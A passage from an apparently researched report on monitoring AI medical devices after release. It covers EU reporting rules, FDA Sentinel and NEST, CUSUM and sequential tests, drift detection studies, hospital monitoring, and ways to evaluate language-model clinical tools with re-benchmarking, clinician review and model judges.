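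The Commission calls the PSUR an important tool but considers the current reporting frequency an unnecessary cost. It estimates that all its simplifications would save more than €3 billion a year. It did not carry out an impact assessment, reasoning that the changes were targeted and would not alter the law's aims. Of the 427 responses to its call for evidence, 260 (61%) came from companies and business associations, and one from a consumer organisation.

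The industry association MedTech Europe (2026) supports the proposal, arguing that open-ended certificates and simpler change control would reduce bureaucracy while keeping patients safe. In EANM's *Proposal for a Revision of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026), nuclear medicine specialists credit the MDR with strengthening surveillance but complain that certification, particularly of software, is slow, complex and expensive. The European Economic and Social Committee (2026), which advises the EU's institutions, also welcomed the simplification, by 191 votes to none with four abstentions.

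The doubts come mainly from national governments. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, reports that member states broadly supported the surveillance changes, but several saw gaps in the rules and worried about the cumulative effect. As the table shows, each change is modest, but together they could let two years pass without anyone outside the company examining a tool that has had several new versions. Notified bodies have a related concern. RAPS's *Notified bodies call for access to Eudamed* reports that a trade group wants them to have access to Eudamed so they can carry out the risk-based oversight in the proposal.

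The industry's argument for less frequent reports is strong for a surgical clamp, whose second yearly report may repeat the first, but weaker for software that changes every few months. Still, the yearly PSUR was already too slow and too diluted to catch most declines in AI tools' performance, so a longer cycle would miss few additional declines if manufacturers measured accuracy in between. The greater loss would be that manufacturers of Class IIa tools would no longer have a fixed date by which to put their judgement in writing.

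The proposal was not yet law on 6 December 2026. The European Parliament's public health committee had approved a version that largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. In June, the Parliament expected to vote on its position in early 2027. The Council had not yet adopted its position, and the two institutions must agree on a common text.

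The proposal would also remove medical devices from most of the AI Act, including the monitoring duty in Article 72, by moving the MDR to a different list in the Act's Annex I. The Commission could then write AI requirements into the device rules, taking into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. But those requirements are in Chapter III and Article 72 is in Chapter IX, so the monitoring duty might not carry over.

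In May 2026, negotiators from the Parliament and the Council instead kept medical devices within the AI Act's high-risk rules, in separate talks on that Act. The June progress report shows that several member states still favoured the Commission's approach, so the device reform could reopen the question.

### What an AI-specific report could add

A PSUR for an AI tool would be much more useful if it added a table of accuracy by version and by patient group. The figures below are for a hypothetical tool that had a bad version for two months of the year.

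| Version | Months in use | Patients with the disease | Found by the tool | Found among patients aged 80 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | January to July | 700 | 630 (90%) | 126 of 140 (90%) |
| 4.2 | August and September | 200 | 170 (85%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| 4.3 | October to December | 300 | 270 (90%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |
| All | Whole year | 1,200 | 1,070 (89%) | 208 of 240 (87%) |

The bottom row is roughly what an ordinary PSUR would contain, if it gave any accuracy figure, and it looks reassuring. The row for version 4.2 shows that the tool performed worse for two months, mostly for older patients. The manufacturer had already replaced that version, but it would still need to find out why its pre-release tests missed the problem, and hospitals might want to recheck older patients' scans from those months.

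The manufacturer should also state how it verified the diagnoses and for what share of patients, because checking mainly patients the tool flagged would inflate every figure in the table. A list of the hospitals where the tool scored lowest, with their scanner software, would help distinguish a bad update from a local fault.

Small groups would remain a problem. Finding 28 of 40 older patients gives version 4.2 a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 82%. A company with fewer customers might have only four or five such patients, and would then have to write that it does not know how well the tool works for them. Notified bodies could ask for more data on that group before the next report instead of accepting "unchanged".

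## Sentinel-style surveillance

A PSUR describes a period that has already ended, so a decline may not appear in one for a year or more. Sentinel-style surveillance looks for problems as they happen, usually by analysing new data every week or month. The name refers to two arrangements. In a distributed network, many organisations run the same analysis on records they already keep. At a sentinel site, staff at a chosen hospital check cases much more thoroughly than staff at other hospitals do.

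### How the FDA's Sentinel System works

Congress told the FDA in 2007 to build an active surveillance system for drugs, according to GAO. The agency started a pilot called Mini-Sentinel in 2009 and launched the full Sentinel System in 2016. Much of the data comes from health insurers, and it stays with them:

1. Each data partner copies its records into a common format, so that a prescription or a hospital stay has the same codes and column names everywhere.
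2. The FDA asks a question, such as whether patients who start one drug bleed more often than patients who start another.
3. A coordinating centre writes a single program to answer it and sends the program to every partner.
4. Each partner runs the program on its own computers and sends back counts, not patients' records.
5. The centre adds up the counts.

The pilot examined about 508,000 first doses of RotaTeq, a rotavirus vaccine, and estimated that the vaccine caused 1.1 to 1.5 extra cases of intussusception, a dangerous bowel blockage, per 100,000 infants. That is six to eight extra cases among half a million children, too few for any single hospital to notice. The FDA added the finding to the vaccine's label in 2013.

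The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a similar network run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, found that a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox caused about one extra fever-related seizure for every 2,300 children, compared with separate injections. The agency's advisers stopped preferring the combined vaccine in 2008.

Mini-Sentinel also helped the FDA investigate a suspected problem that passive reports had exaggerated. Doctors had sent the agency many reports of serious bleeding in patients taking dabigatran, a new blood thinner, and far fewer about warfarin, the old one. But the insurers' records showed more bleeding among new users of warfarin, so doctors had probably reported bleeding more readily for the new drug. This first analysis did not adjust for differences between the patients. A later study of Medicare patients found that dabigatran caused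 less bleeding in the brain but more in the gut.

### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

A 5% false alarm rate is reasonable for a test run once. If a hospital runs the test on each week's new data for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. If each test instead uses all the data collected so far, the chance rises more slowly because consecutive tests share most of their data, but it still reaches about 32% after 50 tests.

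If the hospital made every weekly test much stricter, it would miss most real declines, because one week contains little data. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart solves this by carrying evidence over from week to week.

Suppose a hospital scans about 200 heads a week, 20 of them with bleeding in the brain, and it learns the true diagnosis for every patient. Its AI tool normally misses 10% of bleeds, or two a week. The hospital wants to know if the miss rate doubles to four a week. It picks a reference value halfway between, which is three, and updates a running score each week:

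new score = old score + misses − 3, or zero if the result is negative

The hospital investigates when the score reaches 4. In this example the tool gets worse after week 5.

| Week | Bleeds missed, out of 20 | Change in score | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | +1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | +1 | 1 |
| 7 | 4 | +1 | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
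| 9 | 4 | +1 | 3 |
| 10 | 4 | +1 | 4: alarm |

No single week looks alarming. This tool missed at least four of 20 bleeds in week 4, but a tool that is working normally does so in about 13% of weeks. The score rises only because of the run of bad weeks.

With these settings, the chart gives a false alarm about once every 125 weeks when the tool is working normally, and takes about four weeks on average to detect a doubled miss rate. A rule that judged each week separately and raised an alarm at six misses would give a false alarm every 89 weeks and take about five weeks to detect the same change. A smaller decline, with sensitivity falling from 90% to 85% instead of 80%, takes the chart about 12 weeks on average to detect. By then the hospital has seen roughly 240 bleeds, close to the 253 that a single test would need. Moving the alarm line from 4 to 5 would reduce false alarms to about one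 every six years and add a week to the time needed to detect a doubled miss rate.

Vaccine researchers often use another method, the maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), which statisticians developed for the Vaccine Safety Datalink. At each look, the analyst compares c, the number of events so far, with μ, the number expected if the vaccine is harmless. If c is larger, the test statistic is c × ln(c ÷ μ) − (c − μ), which measures how much better the data fit a raised risk than no increase. The analyst sets a limit for the statistic in advance that keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 5%, however often anyone looks.

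For example, if the plan is to stop after ten expected events, the limit on the log-likelihood ratio is about 3.47. Suppose the analyst expects four seizures by a certain week. Ten seizures give a ratio of 3.16, which is below the limit, while 11 give 4.13 and raise an alarm. A single test planned for that week would have needed only nine seizures, two fewer than continuous monitoring.

MaxSPRT works well for a new product that may have been harmful from the start, but it is slow to detect a good product that becomes bad. Suppose the hospital's tool runs normally for 100 weeks, with 200 misses expected and 200 observed, and then its miss rate doubles. MaxSPRT needs more than 20 weeks to raise an alarm because it pools the new data with the 100 normal weeks. The CUSUM needs about four because its score never falls below zero, so the normal weeks cannot offset the new misses. A manufacturer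 could use MaxSPRT for the first months of each new version, restarting the count each time, and a CUSUM for drift afterwards.

### NEST, the American network for devices

In 2012 Congress extended the 2007 order to cover medical devices, but progress was much slower than for drugs. The FDA published its vision for a national system in 2013. In 2016 it chose the Medical Device Innovation Consortium, a partnership of government and the device industry, to set up a coordinating centre for the National Evaluation System for health Technology (NEST). Medtech Insight's *MDIC Snags $3m For FDA Real-World Evidence Coordinating Center* reports that the consortium received $3 million for this work.

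GAO reported that the centre finished its cloud-based data system in 2021 and had recruited 19 health systems and other data holders by March 2024. It had also approached the Departments of Defense and Veterans Affairs, but neither had joined by June 2024. The FDA planned to begin active surveillance of two devices by December 2024 and to add more over five years if it could find the money. Twelve years after the law passed, the device network had not begun the routine surveillance it was meant for.

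Through interviews, GAO identified two main obstacles. One was funding, and the other was that health records and billing claims seldom include the unique device identifier, the code that shows exactly which product a patient received. Sentinel queries about drugs rely on pharmacy records that name the drug. Without an equivalent record for a device, a query cannot identify the patients who received it.

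### What is missing for an AI tool

The problem is worse for software, because a claim for a head CT scan shows the hospital, the date and the type of scan, but not whether an AI tool analyzed it. In the United States, a few uses of AI have their own billing codes, including automated retinal checks for diabetic eye disease, but these codes do not identify the product or its version.

According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Practical guidance to Post-market surveillance of Artificial Intelligence tools*, British law has required hospitals since October 2024 to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret X-rays, CT and other scans that use ionising radiation. The inventory lists each tool's company, brand and current version, and the years in which the hospital first installed the tool and that version. This would help a network find every hospital with a certain version. But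 a year is too coarse for comparing results before and after an update, and the inventory does not show which scans the tool processed.

Hospitals also need to keep the tool's outputs. In Luis and colleagues' federated monitoring project at two NHS trusts, the software deleted its raw data after 30 days. At one trust, the researchers tried to extract the data too late and lost all the input and output monitoring for that site.

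Outcomes are the hardest part to link to an AI tool. A bleed caused by a drug appears in the patient's record, but when an AI tool misses a bleed, the radiologist will usually find it, and the record will show no sign of the tool's error. With enough patients, a network could still detect a decline in the tool's performance indirectly. Suppose 100 hospitals together do a million head scans a year, 100,000 of them on patients with a bleed, and radiologists catch 95% of the bleeds that the tool misses. If the tool's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, the number of bleeds that both miss rises from 500 to 1,000. Many of those patients will return within days for another scan.

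Some patients return with new bleeds that no one could have seen earlier. If there are 3,000 of them, the total number of patients returning with bleeds rises from 3,500 to 4,000, a difference nearly six times its standard error. A single hospital with a hundredth of the patients would see 40 instead of 35 and would have no reason to worry. But the network could link the rise to the tool only if it knew which hospitals had changed version and when.

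### Monitors that work without diagnoses

Since verified diagnoses are slow and scarce, most hospital studies have tried to detect problems from the model's inputs and outputs alone. They typically compare recent data with older data using maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the distance between two datasets, and raise an alarm if the distance is larger than chance would likely produce.

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested this on the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. They built a model that makes a daily estimate of each patient's risk of dying in hospital within two weeks, and a monitor that tracks the distribution of the model's outputs. They ran both retrospectively, replaying the records as if the model had been in use.

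The monitor raised an alarm after one hospital began ordering fewer tests for BNP, a marker of heart failure, and D-dimer, a marker of blood clots. Accuracy fell too, with the AUROC dropping by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. The fall in BNP testing also coincided with a drop of 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system, although such groups were small. The monitor did not raise an alarm when two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which detects heart damage.

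The Covid-19 results depended on the time window. The monitor detected no shift over the pandemic period as a whole, but with 14-day windows it detected one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown.

Subasri and colleagues also report that, during the pandemic, a model retrained after each alarm beat a locked model by 0.44 in AUROC. That figure is hard to believe. The original model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the disease groups they list, so a locked model 0.44 below that range would have ranked patients worse than chance. Retraining may well have helped, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

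Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested drift detection on 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, near Toronto, using a model that looks for 14 abnormalities. Their monitor, which combined features of the images with the model's outputs, raised an alarm in the first Covid-19 wave, with some delay, although the model's average AUROC hardly changed.

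Kore and colleagues see this as a reason to monitor inputs as well as accuracy, because an alarm can prompt a proper test. The case for monitoring inputs is stronger than the flat AUROC suggests, because a model with a fixed list of 14 findings cannot label a new disease, and a score for those findings cannot reveal that gap. However, the researchers did not correct their tests for repeated checking, so a hospital that ran the method daily would get many false alarms.

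They also measured how much data the monitor needs by artificially varying the patient mix. It detected a 40% increase in male patients with 4,000 images in each set, but not with 500. Sensitivity also varied by age group in ways they could not fully explain. A 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 raised an alarm, but patients over 65 had to increase by 30%. A small clinic might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays, which removes much of the advantage over waiting for diagnoses.

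Detecting a shift and detecting harm are separate tasks. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal numbers that two public chest X-ray models compute from an image, in a direction that each model's final layer ignores. The outputs stayed the same to about 13 decimal places. A monitor on the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six trials, while a monitor on the outputs raised none.

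The researchers then distorted the images in 30 ways, including blur, noise and changes in brightness. The internal monitor raised an alarm for 97% of the distortions and the output monitor for 52%. The average shift in the model's predicted probabilities best predicted how much the accuracy of those probabilities fell, while the internal monitors did no better than always guessing the average loss. For a fall in AUROC, however, one of the internal monitors ranked best, so no single alarm covers every kind of harm. Both models had fallen short of the minimum accuracy set in advance. Real scanner changes may also not resemble artificial blur.

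### Monitoring in working hospitals

Luis and colleagues used a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart to monitor the outputs of two commercial chest X-ray tools. They ran the tools on stored images at two NHS trusts and counted how often each tool reported each finding. A simple model estimated each patient's chance of a positive result from age and sex, and the chart added up the differences between expected and actual results. They set the chart to detect a doubling or halving of the odds of a positive result.

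Four findings triggered an alarm, three for one tool and one for the other. The researchers allowed each chart a 5% chance of a false alarm and did not adjust for the number of charts. If the two tools reported 40 findings between them, there would be 80 charts, and chance alone would produce about four alarms. The study did not measure accuracy, so it cannot show whether the alarms reflected real changes in accuracy or chance. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the monitoring platform.

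The project also tracked whether readers accepted the tools' results. At one trust, acceptance in the fitted model rose from about 70% to about 83% over ten sessions, while at the other it stayed flat. The readers may have learned when to trust the tool, or they may have stopped checking carefully, and nobody can tell which without independent diagnoses.

The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, has more experience with live monitoring. In *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026), its radiology team describes monitoring 17 algorithms that the clinic built, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Staff get automatic daily alerts about technical failures and review usage, failures and drift weekly.

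The simplest signal, the weekly run count, was the most useful. It dropped to zero for two algorithms. In one case, technologists had renamed a type of MRI scan, so the routing software no longer recognised it. In the other, a change in the technical systems had cut the algorithm off. The team fixed the first fault and retired the second algorithm, because another model already did its job. An accuracy test could not have found either fault because the algorithms were producing no results.

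Mayo's examples concern routing, user error and software crashes, not a slow loss of accuracy. Most of the algorithms measure or outline organs, and staff correct the results, so bad results are often visible. A triage tool that fails to flag a bleed is much harder to monitor this way.

### When a drift alarm meant a loss of accuracy

| Event | Did the monitor raise an alarm? | Did accuracy fall? |
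|---|---|---|
| One Toronto hospital ordered fewer BNP and D-dimer tests | Yes | Yes, most clearly in some disease groups |
| Two Toronto hospitals changed their troponin test | No | Not reported |
| Covid-19, Toronto mortality model | Yes in 14-day windows, no for the whole period | Probably, but the reported size is not credible |
| Covid-19, Mississauga chest X-rays | Yes, with a delay | No change in average AUROC |
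| Altered internal numbers in the chest X-ray models | Yes on the internal numbers, no on the outputs | No |

The alarms coincided with a fall in accuracy when the change removed information the model relied on, such as blood test results. Alarms also occurred without a fall in accuracy when the data changed in ways the model ignored, or when the model could still recognise the findings on its list. None of these studies tested the opposite failure, where accuracy falls without an alarm, as might happen under concept drift.

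An alarm may also point to the wrong cause. An input monitor would have detected many shifts in the inputs to the VA's risk score, but retraining the model without the shifted inputs did not reduce the drift. A drift alarm is therefore a good reason to verify a sample of cases, but not to retrain a model or switch it off.

### Sentinel sites

Sentinel sites supply the verified diagnoses that those monitors lack. Public health agencies have long used the method for influenza, asking selected family doctors to test patients with symptoms while other doctors simply treat them. For medical devices, the FDA launched a network called MedSun in 2002 and trained several hundred hospitals to report problems. MedSun improved the quality of reports, but it still relied on someone noticing a fault.

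A sentinel site for AI would need to check cases whether or not anyone suspected an error. For software that reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists reread a random sample of the images the software called normal. A few well-funded sites could do the same for tools that radiologists use, with readers who cannot see the tool's result.

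Suppose 400 hospitals use the same tool and ten of them act as sentinel sites, each verifying 20 patients with the disease every week. Together they verify 200 a week. If a bad update reduces sensitivity from 90% to 85% everywhere, the sentinel sites will have the 253 patients needed to detect it after about nine days, plus the time each diagnosis takes, without any verification at the other 390 hospitals.

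The same ten sites would often miss local faults. If a scanner upgrade causes errors at 20 of the 400 hospitals, there is about a 60% chance that none of the ten is affected. The sites are also likely to be large teaching hospitals with research staff, and their patients, scanners and radiologists may differ from those at a rural clinic. Choosing the sites at random from the tool's customers would reduce this bias, but smaller hospitals would need money and staff to take part.

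### Recent steps by regulators and radiologists

On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) covered which measures and data sources to use, how to balance human review with automatic monitoring, and what should trigger a closer look. The agency was mainly interested in methods "currently deployed at scale in real-world clinical environments". Comments closed on 1 December. The document is not guidance and sets no requirements, but its questions show that the FDA had not yet settled some basic matters, including how to define a decline in performance.

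The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) represents the views of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health organisations. The association asked the FDA to focus on higher-risk devices and address the shortage of money and infrastructure, especially in rural hospitals and those serving poorer patients, 24x7 reported. The American College of Radiology stressed that hospitals should test a tool locally before using it and monitor it continuously afterwards. The shortages the hospital association describes limit how widely hospitals can follow that advice.

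ECRI's contract with the FDA is the most concrete American step so far. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced it on 18 November 2026 at a health technology conference in Las Vegas, according to Health Data Management. The aim is to measure how devices perform over time in the hospitals that use them, which is closer to sentinel sites than to an insurance-claims network. Schabacker did not disclose the contract's value.

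Schabacker also asked who has the authority to act, a practical question that statistical papers tend to skip. A hospital needs to decide in advance who may override a tool, who may suspend it across a department and who may turn it back on. Otherwise, an alarm on a chart might go unread for weeks.

The Royal College of Radiologists' draft guidance gives most of the work to hospital departments. It advises each department to name a person responsible for surveillance and to audit the tool against a reference standard, ideally pathology results or the patient's final outcome. Departments should also compare results between scanners and patient groups, be especially careful after any update, and share their findings. The college keeps a register that shows which other trusts use the same tool.

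The draft describes a case in which a child with bleeding in the brain waited several hours for a radiologist because the triage tool was not designed for children. The radiographer had seen the abnormality but assumed the tool would flag it. Tracking which scans the tool processed would have exposed this gap before anyone was harmed.

Its example audit, for a tool that detects a collapsed lung, is weaker. The simple version reviews every X-ray the tool flagged, which measures positive predictive value but cannot show how many collapsed lungs the tool missed. The fuller version examines disagreements between the tool and the radiologist's report, so, like Assess-AI, it cannot find cases that the tool and the radiologist both missed.

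### A central network or each hospital on its own

Monitoring is cheaper when hospitals share it. Mayo has engineers, dashboards and a committee for its 17 algorithms, and few hospitals could afford the same. A central network builds its software once, but it needs steady public money, and NEST's history suggests that this is hard to obtain. Harvey warns that monitoring after release will benefit patients only if governments enforce and fund it, which applies whether hospitals or a central network do the monitoring.

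Hospitals that see few patients with the disease can also detect a fault sooner by pooling their data, if the fault is widespread. A hospital that sees two such patients a week instead of 20, and updates the CUSUM above after every 20 patients, will take about 42 weeks on average to detect a doubled miss rate. Ten such hospitals sharing one chart would take about four weeks if the fault affected them all. If it affected only one, the pooled miss rate would rise from 10% to 11%, and the chart would barely change.

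A network could keep a separate chart for each hospital, but false alarms would then accumulate. With 400 hospitals of the larger size and one false alarm per hospital every 125 weeks, the network would have to investigate about three a week. Setting the alarm line at 5 would reduce that to a little over one. Dolin and colleagues point to statistical procedures that control false alarms across many monitors at once, which would help. But someone who knows the hospital, usually a staff member, would still have to find out whether it had recently changed a scanner.

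The strongest argument for both arrangements over PMCF studies and PSURs is their independence from the manufacturer, which chooses the measures and writes the conclusions in those studies and reports. Neither arrangement is completely independent, though. The device industry is a partner in the consortium behind NEST. A hospital may have paid a lot for a tool or, like Mayo, built it. A company that sells monitoring software gains from alarms as long as customers find them useful. Publishing the alarm limits in advance and the results for each version afterwards would reduce these conflicts at little cost, whoever runs the monitoring.

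The advantage of local monitoring over a network is that the hospital holds the scans, the tool's outputs and the later diagnoses, and can stop using the tool the same day. However, monitoring may be nobody's job. An interview study, *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, reports that participants commonly had models that worked for one group of patients and failed for others. If no one is assigned to look for such failures, a hospital may never examine the evidence of a decline that it already holds.

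## Follow-up of tools built on large language models

A hospital checks a tool that detects bleeding in the brain by comparing its yes-or-no answer with a later diagnosis. A tool built on a large language model might instead write a four-paragraph reply to a patient's message, and someone has to read that reply and judge whether it was good enough before the hospital has a result to compare.

### Why the usual measures fit badly

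These tools can give different answers to the same question on the same day. In *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for its outside advisers, the FDA notes that developers may intend this variation. Users can also type anything, including combinations of symptoms and test results that nobody tried during development.

One tool may summarise records, suggest diagnoses and draft letters. It can be good at summarising and poor at diagnosis, so a single sensitivity figure cannot describe its performance.

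A medical question often has more than one right answer. If a patient writes about three days of back pain, one doctor may suggest exercise and patience while another offers an appointment that week. Both may be right, provided they also ask about numbness in the groin, a sign of pressure on the spinal nerves that needs emergency treatment. Graders therefore need a list of what an acceptable answer must and must not contain.

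The last difference is that the manufacturer is responsible for the tool's behaviour, but the supplier of the foundation model can change much of it. According to the FDA's briefing, these suppliers do not usually intend their models as medical devices.

### Running the same cases again

A manufacturer or hospital can keep a fixed set of test cases and repeat them on a schedule. The FDA calls this periodic re-benchmarking.

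1. Clinicians write 500 realistic cases, each with its list of required and forbidden content.
2. The hospital runs every case several times when it installs the tool. It stores the answers with the model version, the prompt and any documents the tool retrieved.
3. It repeats the run every month and after any announced change.
4. Graders mark the answers without knowing which run they came from.
5. The hospital compares the old and new marks case by case.

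The repeats matter because the tool may give a dangerous answer only occasionally. If it gives unsafe advice on a chest pain case one time in ten, ten runs have a 65% chance of revealing the problem, and it takes 29 to reach 95%.

Repeated runs also measure ordinary variation, which was not measured when GPT-4 changed a quarter of its radiology exam answers over several months. Suppose two runs on the same day give different answers in 20% of cases, and runs a month apart differ in 21%. That is little evidence that the model or its surroundings changed. If the figures were 5% and 25%, one of them would almost certainly have changed.

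The case-by-case comparison works like a PMCF study that runs two versions on the same patients. Suppose the new version fails 30 cases that the old one passed, and passes 12 that the old one failed. The overall pass rate would fall by only 3.6 percentage points, but if the versions were equally good, a split at least this unfavorable to the new one would occur about once in 250 comparisons.

A fixed set of test cases covers only the patients its writers imagined, so it will not include new drugs or newly common ways of describing symptoms. Most test cases are also single questions, so they cannot show how a tool responds when patients reply and ask again. The FDA is concerned that a conversation may become more directive as it goes on, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary of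 the agency's August discussion paper.

The test cases can also leak into a later model's training data, which will raise the score even if the tool is no better with real patients. Keeping the cases unpublished helps, as does replacing some of them each year, although the new cases will have no earlier results for comparison.

### Clinicians reading a sample of real outputs

A hospital can avoid relying on imagined patients by reviewing the tool's real outputs. It draws a random sample from the previous month and pairs each output with its source, such as the patient's message or a recording of the consultation. Two clinicians grade each output separately, without knowing which version of the tool produced it, and a third settles disagreements. The clinicians grade what the tool wrote before any doctor edited it, and record how much harm each error could have done if left uncorrected.

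Reviewers need the source text to see what a tool left out. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check 12,999 sentences of AI-written consultation notes. They classed 1.47% of the sentences as hallucinations (statements with no basis in the consultation), and 44% of those as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment. They also counted 1,712 omissions, equal to 3.45% of the 49,590 sentences in the consultation transcripts. The study was an experiment with different prompts and workflows, not a check on a tool in live use.

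Hallucination rates depend on whether they are calculated per sentence or per note. At a rate of 1.47% per sentence, a 30-sentence note would have a 36% chance of containing at least one hallucination if errors were independent. A hospital that counted sentences one year and notes the next would therefore see its reported rate rise sharply, even if the tool's performance had not changed.

Reviewers also make mistakes, and when severe errors are rare, false alarms can outnumber real errors. Suppose one output in 1,000 contains a severe error, and a reviewer wrongly calls 0.5% of the sound outputs severe. Among 8,000 outputs, the reviewer would flag about eight real errors and 40 false alarms. If the real error rate doubled, the total would rise from 48 to 56, an increase that would be easy to miss. Requiring two reviewers to agree removes most of the false alarms, but if each reviewer spots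 80% of real errors, both will spot only 64%.

### How many outputs it takes to find a rare severe error

Suppose reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen outputs and find no severe errors. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and at any higher rate it would be smaller. The reviewers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%. When reviewers find no errors, dividing 3 by the number of outputs approximately gives this upper limit. At that rate, a tool that answers 100,000 messages a month could still make about 100 severe errors each month.

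Detecting a change in the rate of severe errors takes more outputs. For a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, the single-test formula used earlier for sensitivity gives ((0.0520 + 0.0376) ÷ 0.001)², or about 8,000 outputs. Reviewers would expect about eight severe errors among them at the old rate and 16 at the new one. With an alarm set at 13 or more, they would catch the doubling 81% of the time and have a false alarm 6% of the time if the rate had not changed.

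| Severe error rate | Clean outputs needed to show that the rate is no higher | Outputs needed to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 800 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 8,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 80,000 |

Reviewing 8,000 outputs at five minutes each would take one doctor about four months of full-time work. That number is enough only if the hospital already knows the old rate. If it has to estimate the old rate from a sample too, it needs about 18,500 outputs from each period.

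### Reading more of the risky cases

Severe errors are more likely in some messages than others, because a tool has far more opportunity to do harm when handling a message about chest pain, a child's dose or suicidal thoughts than a request to move an appointment. Reviewers can therefore read a larger share of the risky messages and correct for the oversampling when they estimate the overall error rate. In the hypothetical month below, a simple keyword rule marks 5% of messages as risky, and the overall rate of severe errors is 0.1%.

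| | Messages | Severe errors | Messages reviewed | Errors reviewers find, on average | Each review counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 5,000 | 80 | 1,000 | 16 | 5 messages |
| Others | 95,000 | 20 | 2,000 | 0.4 | 47.5 messages |
| All | 100,000 | 100 | 3,000 | 16.4 | |

A simple random sample of 3,000 messages would contain three errors on average, so reviewers now have five times as many real failures to learn from. With an alarm set at 24 errors among the risky messages, reviewers would also detect a doubling of the error rate in that group more than nine times in ten, with a 4% chance of a false alarm.

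The raw error rate in this sample is 0.55%, more than five times the true figure. If a manufacturer reported it without correction, its tool would look much worse than it is. If the manufacturer had also switched from random to risk-based sampling during the year, the tool's performance would appear to drop suddenly. Weighting each review by the last column removes the bias. The corrected estimate of 100 errors has a standard error of about 35, compared with 57 for the simple random sample. A simple random sample would need about 7,400 messages to match that precision.

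The weighted estimate is unstable because one severe error among the ordinary messages adds 47.5 to the total. Even so, dropping the ordinary messages would be a serious mistake. Suppose a new model handles calm descriptions of dangerous symptoms badly, and severe errors among the ordinary messages rise from 20 to 120 a month, doubling the overall rate. Reviewers who read only risky messages would see nothing unusual, while those who also read the 2,000 ordinary ones would find two or three severe errors instead of none or one.

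### Using another model as the grader

A second language model can grade every output at little cost. It receives the output, the source and the grading criteria, and returns a score. The developer first compares the grading model's scores with clinicians' scores on a sample, then runs the model on all outputs and sends the worst-scoring ones to people for review.

In 2025, several teams measured how well such judges agree with clinicians. The usual statistic is the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for none.

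- Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, had models grade summaries of patient records on a nine-item form. The best judge reached 0.82 against human graders and took 22 seconds per summary.
- Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *MedHELM*, used a jury of several models on a much wider range of medical tasks. The jury's agreement with clinicians was 0.47. Clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.43.
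- Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *HealthBench*, tested whether a model could decide if an answer met criteria that physicians had written. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had an F1 score of 0.71 and did better than the average physician in five of seven themes. OpenAI created the test as well as the judge.

The gap between 0.82 and 0.47 probably comes mostly from the difference in tasks. A summary can be checked line by line against a record, but clinicians often disagree about what good advice is, which limits how closely a judge can agree with them.

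These figures don't show whether the judge catches rare severe errors, which matters most for safety. A judge could agree with clinicians on 99% of outputs and still miss every severe error. But a judge that catches most of them is very useful for choosing which outputs clinicians read. Suppose a judge catches 90% of severe errors and wrongly flags 2% of sound outputs. In a month with 100,000 outputs and 100 severe errors, it flags 2,088 outputs, 90 of which contain severe errors. Clinicians would find those 90 errors by reading the flagged outputs, but about three by reading the random sample of 3,000.

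Flag counts work much less well for measuring trends. If the supplier updates the judge and it then flags 3% of sound outputs instead of 2%, the monthly total of flags rises from 2,088 to 3,087, and the clinical tool appears to have become 48% worse when it hasn't changed. A tool can also get worse while the judge's scores stay steady, as happened with the AI scribe, where clinicians found more notes without follow-up instructions.

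A hospital can guard against this by keeping a few hundred old outputs with clinicians' grades and having the judge regrade them every month. If the judge's scores move, the judge has changed. Clinicians also need to read a random sample of the outputs the judge passed, since the ten errors it missed are among those outputs. Using a judge from a different supplier reduces but does not remove the chance that both models have learned the same false claim about a drug, because companies train their models on much of the same text.

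### When the supplier changes the model

Some suppliers let customers keep using a dated version of a model, which avoids unexpected changes. Suppliers eventually retire old versions, however, and the manufacturer then has to switch to a newer one. An update can affect a medical tool in ways that have little to do with medical knowledge. For example, the new version may refuse to answer questions about overdoses that the old one answered, or format its replies differently, so that the surrounding software can no longer find the dose.

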